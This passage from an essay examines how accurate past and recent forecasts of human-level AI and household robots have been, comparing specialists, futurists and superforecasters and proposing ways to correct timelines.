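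Disappointment made researchers more careful. Muehlhauser describes a collection with only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. This caution helps explain why the table has nothing between 1973 and 1991. In 1978 John McCarthy reportedly put domestic robots "anywhere from five to 500 years away".

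The later mistake was to assume that programs needed something else before they could use language fluently. Early programs had failed partly because they had no access to what words meant, so researchers looked for a way to supply the meanings. Brooks and Harnad proposed giving machines a body, Lenat proposed a huge store of facts typed in by hand, and Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's methods. Each proposal addressed a real difficulty, but engineers built fluent programs without any of them.

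People who thought language needed a body had little reason to expect good conversation before capable robots. But few of them predicted dates for both, so most of the evidence of what they expected comes from their arguments and research plans. The respondents at AGI-09 were too pessimistic about short Turing tests even though most thought robotics unnecessary. They probably expected that a machine would need broad intelligence to pass. The belief that language needs a body therefore explains only part of the later pessimism.

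Several forecasts fit neither pattern. Turing allowed fifty years for machines to converse by typing, far more than Simon's generation allowed for anything, and did not require the machines to have bodies. Asimov correctly expected that robots would work poorly in 2014. The middle answer in the 1972 poll allowed up to fifty years for human-level machines, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029 without first living in a robot. The 2016 forecast about running underestimated a physical ability.

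Claude Shannon came closest to describing the kind of machine that eventually worked. In a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Groups of components would work together in terms of "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". This describes a neural network fairly well, though modern ones run on digital chips. Shannon gave no date and thought such a machine might be very hard to invent.

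### Bundled abilities, slow adoption and learning from text

None of the five whole-person forecasts has come true, partly because a machine that needs many abilities can't be built until the last of them arrives. If it needs five independent abilities, and each has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year, the chance that all five arrive by then is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Real abilities often depend on the same inventions, which raises the figure, but it stays below 80 per cent unless they all arrive together.

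Simon's "any work" and the RAND panel's robots for sewers, refuse and housework are bundles of this kind. Firschein's robot tutor was another.

Some forecasters also confused invention with adoption. Gartner and South Korea's ministry both predicted the widespread use of machines that nobody had invented. People may not change their habits even when a machine works, as dictation software shows. Adoption can also be faster than earlier products suggest. ChatGPT became common within a year, while robot vacuum cleaners took about a decade.

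The most important idea missing from the early forecasts was that a program could learn language mainly from enormous amounts of existing text. Lenat and Kurzweil came close. Both expected machines to learn by reading, but only after people had supplied the basics in some other way. Without this idea, forecasters could not see why machines might improve quickly at conversation but slowly at housework, for which nobody had comparable records.

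### Did AI specialists do better than outsiders?

The 24 forecasts can't settle this question, because nearly all come from people who worked on AI or computing. Gartner and the South Korean ministry were both too optimistic, but two cases are weak evidence.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of the question. It used a literature search that found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala then compared 62 forecasts they judged to be by experts with 33 by non-experts. A wait of 16 to 25 years was predicted in 34 per cent of the expert forecasts and 39 per cent of the others. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise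 had no visible benefit.

Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a forecast relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

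Armstrong then counted the forecasts again by profession, and the groups appeared to differ. The last column of the table comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the data and a slightly different way of choosing the year.

| Forecasters | Expected a wait of 10–25 years | Expected a wait of over 75 years | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
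| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

Specialists and outsiders disagreed, but we can't tell who was more accurate because none of these median dates had arrived by December 2026. The samples are also small, with six futurists and six others in the last column. Differences between groups may reflect who joins them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. Consistent with the publication bias, survey respondents typically gave dates about a decade later than similar people who made public statements.

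The data give little support to the popular suspicion that forecasters predict human-level AI just in time to save their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala compared 55 forecasts with the forecaster's life expectancy and found only 12 within five years of it. In the edited data, age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait. The recount gives somewhat more support to the suspicion that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, since every group except the outsiders predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years more often than other periods of similar length.

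There are good reasons to expect specialists to struggle with such dates. Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that experts judge best when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. A person forecasting human-level AI usually gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by steady work, which managers can often estimate, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, where nobody could sensibly predict when a proof would come.

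This distinction fits the more accurate forecasts, such as Firschein's forecast of a factory robot and Janet Baker's of dictation software, where most of the remaining work was familiar. But Lenat's forecast for Cyc shows that close knowledge of a project doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A more recent comparison shows how hard it is to tell whether forecasters disagree. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, the researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but that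 they could do every job only by 2116. The superforecasters look far more cautious when compared with the first date than with the second. The wording of the question moved the researchers' date by 69 years, which is more than the 50-year gap between AI researchers and outsiders in the table.

### How often futurists were right

Other studies count how many predictions came true instead of measuring how late they were. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Karnofsky's article *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky chose the three because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally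 known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, ignoring ambiguous cases | Right, counting them as wrong | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

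Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's poor. The figures for difficult predictions support this contrast, but they again leave out ambiguous cases and cover only 21 predictions for Asimov and 17 for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated ones. A few of the scores are also disputable. Heinlein predicted that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb marked this right. When a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky's article, the person who had collected the data agreed to change the score to ambiguous and conceded that most entries were far from cleanly worded forecasting questions. Another reader suspected that science-fiction writers become classics partly because later events make their work look sensible. If so, choosing famous writers would favour good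 forecasters.

An automated check gives the scores some support. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one Asimov article. Ten of them matched predictions on Arb's list, and the model gave seven of those the same score, though its scores were generally harsher. One article is too little to establish how reliable the full set of scores is.

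Dan Luu reached a much gloomier view. Starting from Wikipedia's list of futurists, he found that most had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. The three he could score, Kurzweil, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, were right between 3 and 10 per cent of the time. Luu contrasted them with people who knew their subject in detail, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions about the computer industry right. But Luu admits that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead. The comparison makes it plausible that detailed knowledge helps, but doesn't show how much.

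Part of the gap between Luu and Karnofsky arises because Luu counts near misses as misses, while Karnofsky leaves them out. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* objects that some misses are much worse than others. Suppose one forecast made in 1960 for 2010 comes true in 2011, and another made in 1960 for 1965 never comes true. Both are technically wrong, but the first has a lateness ratio of 1.02, while the second's had passed 13 by 2026.

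Accuracy rates for other futurists also vary. Karnofsky cites a 2002 assessment that found that about 45 per cent of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* were accurate, and two other studies that found rates of 76 and 37 per cent. By the same kind of count, 5 of the 24 forecasts of humanlike machines, or 21 per cent, came true by the predicted date. Humanlike machines may therefore have been harder to predict than technology in general, but the other collections include many easier forecasts, such as Heinlein's prediction that nobody would travel through time.

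## What the record implies for forecasting AI now

Forecasters have usually expected humanlike machines too early, so the simplest correction is to multiply the wait they predict by the median ratio of actual to predicted waits in past forecasts, which is at least 1.8. But forecasts made since 2022 have often predicted dates that were too late, and this correction would have made those forecasts less accurate.

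### Multiplying the wait

Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. He proposes testing for it by asking whether a program given only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

Multiplying his two to three years by 1.8 gives 3.6 to 5.4 years, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2032. The eight forecasts made since 2006 have a median ratio of only about 1.1, which would add at most about four months to his forecast.

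Neither figure is very reliable. The closest comparisons are the five earlier forecasts of machines with most of a person's abilities, but none has come true, so their final ratios are unknown. People also tend to remember spectacular failures, which probably makes the historical ratio too high. Hassabis's forecast also covers a shorter period than any of the 24, the shortest of which allowed four years, and even a modest delay produces a large ratio when the predicted wait is that short.

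Methods have changed too. Simon and Minsky predicted that researchers would find ways to do things nobody could yet do. Today's developers have a method that improves fairly regularly as they add computing power and data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), counts this regularity as real predictive information. Good also moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine later as the years passed, whereas Hassabis has brought his date closer. The remaining steps may still need new ideas, though, and Hassabis, as the head of an AI company, has commercial reasons to sound confident.

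The multiplier adds the most years to the forecasts of people who are already cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of AGI from April and May 2026. For the panel, AGI meant a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Multiplying the 24-year wait by 1.8 would move that date to 2069, but groups like this one have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it.

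### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047, though it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for full automation of every occupation moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

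A change of opinion doesn't prove that the earlier opinion was wrong. This change is also puzzling, because forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. As in 2016, the form of the question mattered. In 2023, respondents who named years expected to wait 17 years for machines that could do every task, while those who gave probabilities expected to wait 34.

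Mathematics gives a clearer test. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for such a solution (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026 AI solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The ratios of actual to predicted time are 0.11 and 0.07. In November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). Armstrong and Sotala had used that conjecture as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict.

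Experts forecast better when the question was looser. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast wasn't wrong, but it gave readers little reason to expect the event about a year later.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions now have answers. Four concerned AI: scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent. The Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, surprised them most. Superforecasters had given it 2.3 per cent and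 specialists 8.6 per cent.

In the same tournament, these forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times the real amount, and the specialists' was 60 times. They underestimated progress in software but overestimated progress in equipment that somebody has to build. This matters for forecasting robots, which need both, although two climate questions and four AI questions are thin evidence.

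Some people did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through social media or a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
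| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five tests of ability, but they predicted too little progress on two and too much on one. Their largest errors were about money and public opinion. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test results about as accurately as people who expected them later, so we can't use the results to decide whose long-range date to believe.

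In 2026 AI progress was faster than even fairly bold forecasts. Todd, who had written in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, predicted that programs would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 per cent by September. He predicted 23 per cent on a hard programming test by the same date, but programs had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* shows that about three quarters of superforecasters had expected programs to score no more than 60 per cent on this test by 2030.

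The research organisation METR measures AI by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In spring 2026 the expert panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about three and a half hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the panel was still answering.

### Adjusting for who is forecasting, and what

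Company leaders, by contrast, predicted progress too early. Todd estimates that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. He considers this only slightly too optimistic, and a delay of at most a year is small. But the lateness ratio, the actual time divided by the predicted time, ranges from 1 to 3, which is no better than the record since 1950.

If leaders' forecasts typically come true up to a year late, however far ahead they look, AGI should arrive within four years of Hassabis's statement. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, AGI could take nine years. We can't tell which pattern is right from forecasts that looked only six months ahead.

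AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher view of public predictions. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site names no authors. It deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its score of one in five doesn't apply to forecasts in general, but it is reasonable evidence that loud predictions should be discounted.

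*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an especially bold scenario, did better. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story, a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their even-odds dates were somewhat later. Scoring the title as an even-odds forecast therefore makes them look more optimistic than they were.

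There is a case for lengthening company leaders' timelines and shortening those of expert panels, at least for written tests. For such tests, the current trend is a better starting point than either. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no good evidence that it beat the rule.

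Extending a trend takes some care. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often used a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Low scores tend to grow by multiplying, so a program that goes from 2 to 4 per cent has advanced about as much as one that goes from 10 to 20 per cent.

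Forecasts of AGI have no such curve to follow, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration. They advise governments to prepare for several futures and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. This advice, like Licklider's in 1960, is useful even if every forecast date is wrong. One trigger they suggest for reconsidering is AI that can finish multi-week software projects on its own.

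Forecasters can now also consult AI systems. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. No one knows how far this skill extends to unusual questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. An AI forecast about AGI in 2050 would take decades to check.

### Taking a humanoid forecast apart

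A forecast about a robot usually covers several abilities, and each needs its own estimate. According to The Robot Report (2026), for example, 1X expected to ship its first Neo household humanoids to American homes in 2026. A handful of deliveries would fulfil this forecast, even if remote operators did most of the chores. The table compares the forecast with what many people would take it to mean.

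| Component | Enough to ship Neo in 2026 | Enough for Neo to keep house alone |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Follow simple requests | Understand vague requests and ask when unsure |
| Perception | Show an operator the room | Find and recognise things in any home |
| Manipulation | Do a few chores, with an operator for the rest | Handle wet, soft and breakable objects |
| Reliability | Satisfy patient early buyers | Work for months without a serious mistake |
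| Cost | $20,000, or $499 a month | Less than paying a person for the same work |
| Acceptance | Some enthusiasts | Ordinary families who will live with it |

When 1X took its first orders, engineers could already do nearly everything the first column requires. The second column can't be complete until its slowest entry is achieved, which is probably manipulation or reliability. So even if 1X keeps its promise, we would learn almost nothing about when robots will do housework unaided.

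Forecasts of a single component are easy to misread in the same way. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 people together gave a 74 per cent chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). At exactly $20,000, Neo would narrowly miss the price limit. If someone accepts the 74 per cent and thinks such a robot would have an even chance of doing most housework unaided by the same date, the chance of both is 37 per cent, before allowing for reliability or for whether families want one.

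The second figure in that calculation must be the chance that the robot can do housework, given that a cheap robot exists. The method can also miss shortcuts. A forecaster in 2020 who would not predict sales until robots could manipulate objects well would not have expected 1X to sell a robot with a human operator ready to help.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a page about manual jobs, disagree about how soon the components will work together. One calls humanoids experimental because they use a lot of energy, move slowly, cost too much and have immature perception and dexterity. Another expects real effects soon because robot companies are directly targeting these jobs.

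### Whether language and video are enough for robots

Optimists expect the approach that worked for language to work for movement. A robot's control program can learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. The Robot Report describes a model that does this, reasons about the task before acting, and applies what it learns on one robot to others with different bodies. If this transfer works widely, each company's robots can learn from many kinds of machine, and videos of people cooking and cleaning could teach robots housework, much as written text taught language models to converse. A language model already contains much of the background knowledge a robot servant needs, such as where to put the milk.

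The other side thinks physical skill is a separate and slower problem. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says future progress depends on high-quality training data, which is far scarcer for robots than for language. Simulated practice helps, but it leaves out much of the real world's complexity and needs costly calibration. A video of someone opening a jar also doesn't record how hard they grip.

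Brooks adds that making a machine work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. His example is a driverless taxi that dropped him off somewhere other than his house after he had spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Much of the disagreement is about whether video can replace touch in training robots. If it can, robots might improve almost as suddenly as chatbots did. Otherwise, companies will have to gather experience by running robots, and progress will depend on how many are at work. Humanoids were still doing hardly any housework in 2026, which so far supports the slower forecast for that kind of work. This is weaker evidence about factories, where engineers can control the surroundings and repeat the same movements thousands of times.

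A more radical position is that machines need a grasp of the physical world before they can reason reliably about anything. Sarma and colleagues describe sceptics who think AGI requires fundamental breakthroughs, for instance in world modelling, which gives a program an internal model of how things behave. The most sceptical put AGI in the 2050s or later. The proofs of 2026 count against the idea that abstract reasoning needs a body, though a defender can reply that mathematics depends less on experience of the world than any other subject does. But even if the sceptics are right that programs lack a world model, a program might build one from video, so it wouldn't necessarily need a body.

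### Do forecasters now give too much weight to language?

As recently as 2023, many AI researchers still underestimated how hard manual work is to automate compared with intellectual work. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science. No manual trade was among the top five categories. The respondents worked in computing and may have named the jobs they knew best. However, they also expected robots to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in 27, and AI solved one after three.

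Others may now be making the reverse mistake. The half of Epoch AI's respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030 apparently included physical work, which would mean they were predicting robot plumbers and nurses within about five years. Sarma and colleagues note that the forecast time to AGI on Metaculus has shrunk from about 50 years to about five, even for definitions that include robotics. Progress in mathematics and programming is strong evidence about when machines will do desk work but much weaker evidence about when they will do plumbing, so a forecaster who moves both dates by the same amount is giving progress in language too much weight.

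Definitions add to the risk, because a reader who pictures a humanlike machine will expect more than either forecast covers. The expert panel's definition of AGI requires only non-physical work, and Hassabis is talking about cognition, so either forecast could come true without robot housemaids.

The best reason to shorten a robot forecast because of progress in language models is that AI may speed up robotics research. Programs that write most of a laboratory's code and design its experiments could solve control and perception problems sooner than the past record of robotics suggests. Production would still take time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, consider a sudden leap in robots' abilities and point out that robots, unlike software, are physical objects. A company could, within a day, send a better control program to every robot it had sold, but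 it would need factories, motors and batteries to build more.
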